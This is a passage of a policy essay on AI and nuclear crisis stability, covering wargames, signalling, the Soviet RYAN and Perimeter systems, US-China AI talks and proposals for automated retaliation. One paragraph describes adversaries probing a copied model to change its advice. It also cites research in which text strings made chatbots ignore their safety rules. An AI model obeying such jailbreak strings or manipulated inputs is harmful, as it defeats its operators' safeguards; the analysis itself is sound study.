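In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a crisis game to test how people respond to this danger. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

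The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A second group learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. A third group had both the exploit and this vulnerability, and a control group had neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, all of which had the exploit. The rate was 21% among teams with only the exploit and 11% among those that were also vulnerable. If the four groups were about the same size, these percentages represent roughly six teams and three, so the difference could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why all nine or so had the exploit, since half the teams didn't have it.

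The exploit lowered L1, because it seemed likely to prevent retaliation. The vulnerability should have raised L2, because a team that waited might lose its deterrent. But the teams that had only the vulnerability were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario. About half of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. So the opportunity to disarm the neighbour moved players towards a strike, but the fear of being disarmed mostly did not.

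Players also trusted the exploit more than their briefing justified. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability with almost the same uncertainty, but players tended to emphasize the exploit and downplay the vulnerability. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only the exploit used it, as did 92% of the teams that also had the vulnerability. Over 30% of the teams without such an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Schneider later wrote that players with little nuclear expertise were the most inclined to use the exploit and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

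The danger from vulnerability to cyberattack developed more slowly. Some teams planned to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or by letting lower-ranking commanders authorise a launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour. Under that order, a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. This evidence comes from the teams' written plans, and Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams planned to automate retaliation or delegate launch authority.

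The game tested only part of the paradox. Both states were equally strong, and the vulnerability affected their nuclear command rather than the networks their armies and air forces depended on. Nobody played the neighbour, so no team faced a response to its plan. The researchers also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that if it had no effect, weaker ones would be unlikely to have one either. Because it did have an effect, the percentages may overstate the effect of a real exploit.

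Other evidence is more reassuring. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews studies of real cyber operations, wargames and surveys, and reports that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from 2023 in which experienced national security officials and experts faced a rival whose use of AI varied at random. The rival's level of AI use had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

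Most real cyber operations, however, have taken place when neither side expected a major war within days. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on the geopolitical situation. A state might be content to spy on a network for years, but once war seemed close, it might feel it had to use its access before losing it. In the wargame, use of the exploit rose sharply as the crisis got worse, which fits this account.

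### Drills and fallback systems

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them a simulator. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving instead of specific responses. She also saw that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

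Such training is hard to defend in a peacetime budget. Suppose that unit B, which is right 95% of the time with its software and 50% without it, starts regular manual drills. Because it has less time to practise with the software, its accuracy with it falls to 94%, while its accuracy without it rises to 75%. The drills raise the unit's overall accuracy if the software is down more than about 4% of the time. At the peacetime rate of 1%, they lower it slightly. In a war with the software down half the time, they raise it from 72.5% to 84.5%.

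Hegseth's order to review funding for exercises that don't meaningfully include AI need not rule out this training. A unit could begin an exercise with its AI tools and lose them halfway through. The loss should come without warning and last long enough for people to stop waiting for the tools to return. In some exercises the tools should keep running but give false information, because a unit that has practised only with tools that shut down may not recognise false output. Umpires could record how long the staff took to notice and what they stopped doing, which would give the commander some basis for predicting how they would behave in war.

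Schneider recommends buying equipment that people can also operate by hand, and planning campaigns that can continue without a network. She concedes that this is expensive and takes training time away from more effective ways of fighting. Old equipment can have accidental advantages. In 2016 American nuclear command still relied partly on floppy disks, which were harder to hack, though government auditors wanted them replaced. A backup is of little use if it shares the main system's weakness, as a paper target list does when it is printed from a corrupted database.

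Drills and fallbacks would also change an attacker's calculation. If they halved the damage from losing the networks, the dependent side's L2 would fall from 200 to 150 and its threshold would rise from 30% to 40%. If the opponent knew about the drills and fallbacks, its L1 would also rise, because it could no longer expect such a weak response.

Units that lose contact with their headquarters also need to know what they may do on their own. Standing authority to act keeps a force working when its networks fail, so an enemy gains less by attacking those networks. In the wargame, some teams extended this authority to nuclear weapons, which made an accidental launch more likely. A safer order for a conventional unit would let it defend itself when cut off but not start an attack, though a frightened crew may find it hard to tell defending from attacking.

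## What an opponent can infer from forces that rely on machines

When a crew has lost its networks, an opponent sees only an aircraft turn or a ship stop, and has to work out whether the other government meant anything by it and, if so, what.

### How states read each other in a crisis

Governments in a crisis send messages through words and military actions. Words alone are weak evidence of intent, because a government that is bluffing can make the same threats as one that is serious. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a threat more believable. A government can accept a loss at once, for example by mobilising its reserves, or it can make backing down more damaging later, for example by promising in public to defend an ally. Both methods discourage bluffing governments more than those that mean to fight.

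Suppose a determined government would send its fleet to sea 80% of the time and a bluffing one 20%. If an opponent thought the two equally likely and then saw the fleet leave, it would be 80% sure that the government was determined. If 90% of determined governments and 80% of bluffing ones would issue a stern statement, hearing such a statement would raise the opponent's estimate only from 50% to 53%.

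Restraint is also a signal, but it is easy to misread because a pause in fighting can show goodwill and also give an army time to repair and reload. In December 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began a 37-day pause in the bombing of North Vietnam, partly to show that he was willing to negotiate, and Hanoi called it a trick.

An opponent also has to judge whether the other side's leaders ordered the action it observed. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba fired a missile without Moscow's permission and shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, killing the pilot. Several of President Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate. Kennedy put off retaliating, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day.

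### Doubt about who acted, and who is watching

When a military force relies on machines, an opponent has more possible explanations for its actions. If an uncrewed patrol boat crosses a disputed boundary, a leader may have ordered the crossing, staff may have followed a program's recommendation, or the boat's software may have set the route without human direction.

Suppose that a government preparing to attack would order such a crossing 60% of the time, and a government not preparing to attack would order one 5% of the time. If the opponent had put the chance of an attack at 20%, a crossing would raise that estimate to 75%. Now suppose that the boat also crosses 30% of the time when nobody orders it to. It then crosses 72% of the time if the government is preparing to attack and about 34% of the time if it is not, so a crossing raises the opponent's estimate only to 35%.

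An opponent that doesn't know how the boat behaves will still estimate 75%, and may prepare for a war that nobody is planning. An opponent that does know will stay calmer, but it will also discount a crossing that the government ordered to send a serious warning. A government that ordered the crossing can also blame the software.

The opponent may be relying on machines too. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a program that rates the threat by counting missile launchers within range would give a force the same score whether it had paused or was about to fire. A person might notice that the force had paused just after its country's foreign minister asked for talks.

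Faster exchanges leave people less time to notice what is happening. If two automated systems each return fire within two minutes, they can exchange 30 shots in the hour that a government might need to agree on a pause and announce it. Officials would then be trying to signal restraint while their own forces were still firing.

### The RAND game and the risk to people aboard

RAND's study was exploratory and drew on a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. The players had both crewed and uncrewed forces, and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. RAND distinguished between who makes a decision, a person or a machine, and whether anyone is physically at risk. Each combination presents an opponent with a different problem:

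| Who decides to fire | People aboard | What an opponent faces |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | An attack would kill people, but someone can choose not to shoot back |
| A person | No | An attack would destroy only equipment, and someone can let it pass |
| A machine | Yes | An attack would kill people, and the reply may come before any leader has considered it |
| A machine | No | An attack would destroy only equipment, but may still set off an automatic reply |

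Letting machines make the decisions while people are aboard looks like the most dangerous combination, because a mistake could cause deaths before anyone could hold back. RAND concluded more cautiously that different mixes of people and machines could affect how two sides escalate.

In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. It is doubtful that this would work outside a game, because an opponent can't see a ship's software settings the way it can photograph a ship leaving port. A government could announce that it had switched its ships to automatic fire, but it could make the same announcement as a bluff.

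RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. The usual reasoning is that troops in an attacker's path act as a tripwire, since their deaths would commit their government to fight, while the loss of a drone would commit it to much less. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that players who lost a drone retaliated less than those who lost a crewed aircraft.

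This makes uncrewed forces safer after a clash but may make clashes more common, because an opponent expects to get away with shooting at them. The tripwire may also be weaker than governments hope. In a survey experiment, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found little evidence that the deaths of American troops would make the American public much more willing to fight. RAND's players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally.

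### The CSIS trial

The CSIS games of 2023 were a more controlled test. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a nuclear state called Green. Green had promised to protect a small ally, Orange, against a nuclear rival, Purple. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew that Purple's AI capabilities were comparable to Green's, while the other knew only that Purple had AI, not how good it was or how Purple used it.

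In the first round, each player chose three responses to a crisis from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then carried out a limited strike on Orange, and in the third round it launched widespread attacks on both countries, including on Green's early-warning radars. CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated regardless of what the players did.

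CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose, the forcefulness of their first responses, the parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or their ratings of the nuclear risk. Over 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. They treated the crisis as a contest between human leaders and looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders.

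The third round was an exception. Players who understood Purple's AI chose limited strikes, hoping to leave both Purple's leaders and its algorithms a way out. Those who did not understand it struck harder, though without nuclear weapons, and argued that this would end the fighting sooner. The difference was statistically significant, but CSIS reported about six comparisons. If they were independent and AI made no difference to any of them, at least one would still have about a one-in-four chance of looking significant.

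The first-round results hint at the same thing, though less strongly. Players who understood Purple's AI expected its sensors to notice small signals, so they chose the mildest responses ten times, against four times for the other players. The others more often chose medium-strength responses (23 times against 14) to test what Purple could do. If the effect is real, people who don't understand an opponent's machines are more likely to probe, and the opponent may mistake the probing for preparations to attack.

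Some players worried that Purple's warning software would wrongly classify extra reconnaissance flights as a threat. CSIS argues that a program trained on past data would probably classify them as routine, because the data would include many such flights and hardly any wars. That is reassuring if the crisis is routine, but the same program could also classify preparations for a real attack as routine. A program with a few alarming examples in its training data might instead classify routine flights as a threat.

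### How both games can be right

The RAND and CSIS games tested different things, so their findings on whether AI causes escalation do not necessarily conflict. RAND's players could give their systems more autonomy, and the systems' speed then led to escalation. In the CSIS games, people discussed and chose every response before any machine could act. A crisis could easily involve both wise advisers and a dangerous clash between automated ships.

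The CSIS games also varied what players knew about Purple's AI, but Purple always had some, so the games cannot show what would happen if a rival had none. They cannot show two sides misreading each other either, because Purple's script did not react to Green's signals.

With so few players, a trial could miss even a large effect. Suppose 20% of advisers would choose an aggressive response when they understood a rival's AI and 50% when they did not. A trial with about 15 people in each group would miss that difference more than half the time. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, more varied levels of AI and more people from outside the United States.

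RAND's evidence is also weaker because its game had no comparison group. The players might have escalated even with crewed ships and slower decisions. The game does show that, under at least some rules, a fast exchange can go further than people intend. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times with real teams on both sides, randomly varying how fast the machines respond and whether the ships have crews.

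### A computer model of the American threat

A government can also use machines to forecast what its opponent will do. The best-known attempt began in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers to watch for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

The KGB told officers at its London station to watch for lights and cars at government buildings late at night, according to instructions later published by the defector Oleg Gordievsky. The officers were also to check the price paid to blood donors, although British donors give blood for free. East German intelligence files released after the Cold War contain a later catalogue of 292 indicators. If each indicator had a 5% chance of appearing in any peacetime week, about 15 would appear in an average week.

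The programme also included a separate computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a 1990 report declassified in 2015. According to the board, the model used some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The Soviets reportedly considered themselves safe at 60% and preferred 70%. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%.

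A falling score of this kind is weak evidence that the other side intends to attack. If the Soviet economy slowed, the score would drop even if nobody in Washington had changed a plan. American officials who didn't know about the model could not have known what would reassure the people who read its results. They might have given a friendly speech, which would not have raised a score that depended on steel production.

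Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The advisory board thought that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. American intelligence analysts had concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argued that RYAN was still taking shape in 1983 and that the fear of war that autumn is largely a myth.

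Gordievsky said that KGB officers in London doubted that the West was about to attack, but reported worrying signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then have read those reports as confirming its fears, so an alarming forecast could exist even if few people believed it. The declassified documents do not link any particular military decision to the computer's score, so the programme is better evidence of how such a forecast can go wrong than of how close it brought anyone to war.

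Modern software can process far more data, but there have been few nuclear crises for it to learn from. Johnson, writing for CSIS, points out that an AI forecasting a nuclear-armed opponent would have to depend on simulated data. Even if 20 comparable crises have ended without nuclear use, the true chance of nuclear use per crisis could still plausibly be anything from zero to about 14%. Simulations can supply thousands of examples, but those examples reflect whatever their designers believed about the opponent.

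Johnson also notes that an adversary in war rarely follows the same rules and often tries to change them. An opponent that suspects a computer is forecasting its moves has a reason to act in ways that the computer's data does not cover.

### When the opponent has a copy

An opponent with a copy of a government's model could run it through a planned crisis thousands of times and see what it advised. Suppose that officers choosing between two actions follow their model's advice nine times out of ten, and that the opponent's copy matches that advice nine times out of ten. The opponent would then forecast the officers' decisions correctly about 82% of the time.

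An opponent could obtain an exact copy of a model by spying or hacking, but may not need one. American personnel use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok models, and foreign intelligence officers can question the public versions. They would still lack the classified data and instructions given to the versions American personnel use. Hegseth's policy of fielding new models within 30 days also means a stolen copy soon goes out of date.

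Some of what the opponent learned might reassure it. If its copy of the model never recommended striking first, even in a severe crisis, the opponent would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. But it could also use the copy to find the largest provocation that the model recommended ignoring, and go no further than that. The government would then give way repeatedly, without knowing that its opponent had found the limit in advance.

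Manipulation is a more serious danger. An opponent with a copy of the system can alter a report, an image or the position of a ship until the copy changes its advice, then try the same alteration on the real system. If one alteration in 1,000 changes the advice, trying 5,000 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. The copy need not be exact. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available language models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety rules, and many of them also worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers had no copy of.

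Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* reported in 2018 that experts convened by RAND feared commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. Armed forces are also considering how to feed one another wrong information. ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won* describes a later RAND report on "fog of war machines", AI that would hide forces from an enemy, for example by directing swarms of decoys.

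Players in the CSIS games discussed confusing the programs that help Purple's leaders analyse a crisis, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. But some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old data and giving worse advice. An attacker who changes an opponent's picture of a crisis can no longer predict that opponent from its usual behaviour, and may cause the opponent's programs to report an attack that isn't happening.

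A government can defend against a copied model in several ways. It can keep the data and instructions secret, check important inputs against a source that the opponent cannot alter, and have some staffs reach a judgement without the model. It could also add randomness to the advice, so that an opponent with a copy could no longer be sure what the model would advise, but this would also make the government's own officers harder for their commanders to predict.

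### Unpredictability as a strategy

Some strategists think a government should want its opponent to be unsure what it will do. Schelling's version of this idea is the threat that leaves something to chance. A threat to create some risk of nuclear war over a small island is easier to believe than a threat to start one, because starting one would be ruinous for both sides.

Suppose one state values an island at 30, its opponent values it at 10, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. The first state sends ships close to the opponent's, which creates a 2% chance of a war that neither wants. Each side's expected loss from that risk is 20. This is less than the island is worth to the first state but more than it is worth to the opponent, so the opponent should withdraw.

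The threat works only if the opponent knows about the risk and can end it by withdrawing. The first state also has to judge the risk correctly. If automated weapons on the ships raise the real chance of war to 10%, the average loss is 100, and neither state would stay if it knew. If both still believe the chance is 2%, the first state stays and faces an average loss far greater than the island's value.

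A risk that leaders do not control can also persist after their opponent gives way. Suppose a state will strike first if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. It sees a 50% chance that the other side's leaders will order one, so it waits. It then comes to believe that, even if they give no such order, there is a 25% chance that their machines will start an attack anyway. Its estimate rises to 62.5%, and it strikes. Giving way in the dispute would not have removed the danger from the machines.

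The "madman" strategy creates doubt about what a leader will do rather than about how events will unfold. Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, said Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping that Moscow would notice and press Hanoi to make concessions, but Hanoi made none. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the alert from declassified records, found that Nixon had not told the commanders carrying it out what it was for, so they could not have known which of their actions might send the wrong message.

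Other evidence is mixed. Roseanne McManus compared leaders' reputations and found that a reputation for madness generally hurt a leader's ability to deter challenges, though it could sometimes help in crisis bargaining. In survey experiments, Joshua Schwartz found that seeming mad gave leaders some advantage against foreign opponents but reduced their support at home. One likely reason for the weak results is that a threat also implies a promise to leave the opponent alone if it complies. An opponent has little reason to give in to someone who seems just as likely to attack afterwards.

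A leader who hints that his AI might do something rash faces the same difficulty. The threat may be believable, because people know that AI systems make mistakes. But the leader cannot promise that the system won't do anything rash if the opponent backs down, unless he controls it so well that the original threat becomes doubtful. Delegation can still support a limited threat. For example, if a ship is openly set to fire automatically at incoming missiles, the opponent knows what will trigger the response and can avoid it.

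### What an incident channel can do

A communication channel between governments lets one side explain an action before the other decides what it means. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why. The Soviet navy was nearby and might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an American intervention.

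An explanation is more credible when a government backs it with an act. Suppose an uncrewed boat fires on a ship, and the victim thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that a government whose boat misfired would claim an accident 95% of the time, while one that attacked on purpose would make the same claim 60% of the time. The claim then raises the victim's belief in an accident only from 50% to 61%. If the first government would also withdraw its boats 90% of the time and the second only 10%, seeing the boats leave would raise that belief further, to 93%.

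In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council referred to AI. The two governments also announced a continuing dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

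It is unclear whether the channel covers military accidents. The first talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. He described a direct way to warn of serious incidents involving AI, and in November he was still describing it as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A company losing control of its model would fit that description, but a boarding ordered because of a chatbot's mistake might not, since the officers would have acted on a false report without knowing that AI was involved.

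EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

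The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. It also asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

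If an officer approves 20 targets with one click, a human is involved, but an opponent could not see the difference from the missiles alone. The word "major" also leaves a gap, because an automated clash between two small boats is not a major operation, though it could lead to one.

Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next US-China dialogue on AI would take place on 27 November. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding on human involvement would work. At the start of December, there was still no public sign that the dialogue had taken place or that the incident channel was in use.

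Even a working channel helps only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has sometimes treated contact as a favour to withhold when relations are bad, which is when a channel matters most. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), calls for "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline maintain such a habit by exchanging test messages every hour.

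The two armed forces could start by telling each other which kinds of uncrewed ships and aircraft may fire without a person's approval, what distance to keep from them, and what signal means that one has malfunctioned. They could then rehearse a false alarm with the officers who would take the call in a real incident. These steps are narrower than a general promise about AI, and neither side would have to reveal its software. An officer who saw an uncrewed boat cross a boundary would have some way of finding out whether anyone had sent it.

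## Automated retaliation as a way to remove human choice

An opponent who knows that a ship will fire automatically at incoming missiles does not have to consider whether its captain would hesitate. Some strategists have applied the same reasoning to nuclear retaliation, where hesitation is more likely. Striking back after a nuclear attack cannot save those already killed, and may provoke a second attack on the survivors. An enemy might therefore attack in the hope that the country's leaders would do nothing. If a machine were bound to retaliate, the enemy would have much less reason to take that risk.

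How much the machine adds depends on how much the enemy doubted the leaders. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 if its victim did nothing and lose 1,000 if its victim retaliated, and call the chance of retaliation q. The attack pays only when

100 × (1 − q) > 1,000 × q,

or when q is below 1/11, about 9%. If the attacker already thinks retaliation is 80% likely, a machine that makes it certain changes nothing. It makes a difference only when the attacker expects almost no chance of a response. The attacker might expect to kill the leaders before they could give an order, or the threat might be to start a nuclear war over something small, which hardly anyone would believe.

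### Herman Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist (not the Kahn of the West Point study), described an extreme version of this idea in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, excerpted in *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). He imagined a device that could destroy all human life and would cost perhaps $10 billion. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States would trigger it if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded in the country. Apart from possible coding errors, the device seemed ideal for deterring a direct attack.

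He then imagined using it against lesser provocations. The United States would publish a list of acts the Soviet Union must not commit, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected one. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

Herman Kahn argued against automatic retaliation devices such as the doomsday machine. According to the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine was not controllable, because if deterrence broke down it would kill too many people with no chance for anyone to intervene. He worried more about a milder version, the "Homicide Pact Machine", which would automatically destroy both countries after any nuclear attack. He thought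 it was dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

### What Perimeter could do by itself

The Soviet Union built something closer to the homicide pact in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, would have used the ordinary Soviet arsenal. Once someone activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found signs of them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it was designed to assume the leaders were dead and pass on the authority to launch. Special rockets would then broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

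Accounts differ on whether the Soviet system still needed a person to launch the missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz, two political scientists whose experiments on automated threats appear below, write that authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) also calls the system "semiautomated". But Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would have launched all the remaining missiles once its sensors detected an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

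Part of the confusion may come from an earlier, fully automatic design. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet leaders considered such a system but decided to leave the final step to a few duty officers deep underground. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, who may have been describing different versions. Russian commanders said in 2011 that the system was on combat duty and in 2018 that it had been improved, but Russia benefits if its enemies believe these claims.

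If Hoffman is right, Perimeter still left the choice to humans, but moved it from the country's leaders to officers who could not contact anyone and would have known about the attack mainly from the machine's sensors. Their superiors could hardly have predicted what these officers would do.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, although a system can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Perimeter was probably meant to reassure Soviet leaders instead. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real rather than launch at once for fear of losing the chance. Automated retaliation used this way could make a war started by a false alarm less likely.

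### The British experiments on automated threats

Perimeter was meant for a country already under attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), later published in *International Organization* as *Delegating Destruction* (2026), tested whether automation could also help an aggressor. British participants read about a hypothetical crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

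In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the second version, that the system was on. The table compares responses to the two threats.

| Participants | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing it |
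|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public (September 2023) | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public (February 2024) | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament (October 2024) | No clear difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. The second study dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might allow someone to override the computer. Each MP read both threats, in random order, to get more information from a small sample. Reading both may have drawn their attention to the difference between them.

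The MPs' answers are puzzling because they were more willing to back down from the automated threat but did not think it was more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that facing an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Neither explanation depends much on automation removing Putin's power to hesitate.

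In the first study, automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line, by over 13 points. The estimated danger of crossing the line rose by about the same amount, 12 points, so automation would have given people no extra reason to comply if they had compared the two risks. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might make people back down anyway. It might, but the automated system would still be running after they backed down and could still launch by mistake.

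A third group read a vaguer Russian threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Both explicit threats were more credible and effective than the vague one, which is evidence against using deliberate unpredictability to coerce an opponent.

Participants in these studies knew that Putin's automated retaliation system was real. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real opponent would have to wonder whether he was bluffing. A government is unlikely to show its enemy the source code, and it has a reason to lie about having such a system if the claim brings an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a threat can work without being fully believed, but the experiments did not vary how sure participants were. The effects were also modest. Even when the automated threat was confirmed, more than 40% of the public in the first study supported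 crossing the line.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known American proposal is defensive. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that new weapons are leaving the president too little time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes, and low-flying Russian cruise missiles that are hard to detect might arrive with even less warning.

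Lowther and McGiffin considered three options that all had serious drawbacks: building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first on intelligence that an attack was coming, and threatening opponents with attacks that would give them equally short warning, until they negotiated. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and order the launch. This system would go further than Perimeter because it would assess the attack and select the response itself.

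Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described two modes for the system. In manual mode, it would speed up the warning and show the president the response closest to the one chosen in peacetime. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis and announce to the enemy, it would order that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they disagreed, but the algorithms might share mistakes because they would all have to train on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin also point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president with under ten minutes to decide would be doing it for the first time. Presidents therefore have good reason to practise whether or not the system is built.

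*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes that the danger is new. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it could give leaders more time, although they would not know where it would land. Russia's nuclear torpedo can reach ports but not Offutt Air Force Base, which is far inland in Nebraska. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. The United States also always has missile submarines at sea that would survive a surprise attack on the capital.

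O'Brien wants AI to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Software that found such connections could calm a crisis or at least inform the people handling it. He argues that launching weapons is different because an enemy will feed the sensors false data beforehand and destroy some of them once fighting starts. The Go program that Lowther and McGiffin mentioned, which became the world's best player, did not face this problem because it always had accurate data on where the stones were.

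He would rather protect the people who decide. The United States could add mobile command posts, equip the president's aircraft to refuel in the air, or give submarine commanders a sealed letter of instructions, as British prime ministers do. The letter also ensures that an attack on the capital does not prevent retaliation, but it leaves a person to judge whether the capital has really been destroyed.

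### The trade between two kinds of error

Suppose a false attack signal passes a system's automatic checks once every 50 years on average. A fully automatic system would then launch in error once every 50 years. If a person had to approve each launch and rejected 95% of false signals, an erroneous launch would happen once every 1,000 years.

| False signals the person rejects | Erroneous launches | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
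|---|---|---|
| None (full automation) | Once in 50 years | 63% |
| 50% | Once in 100 years | 39% |
| 95% | Once in 1,000 years | 5% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows how often a false signal would get through or how often people would err under nuclear attack. Officers in Colorado and Moscow have rejected a handful of serious false alarms, but even a record of five out of five would be consistent with officers rejecting as few as about 55% of false alarms in the long run.

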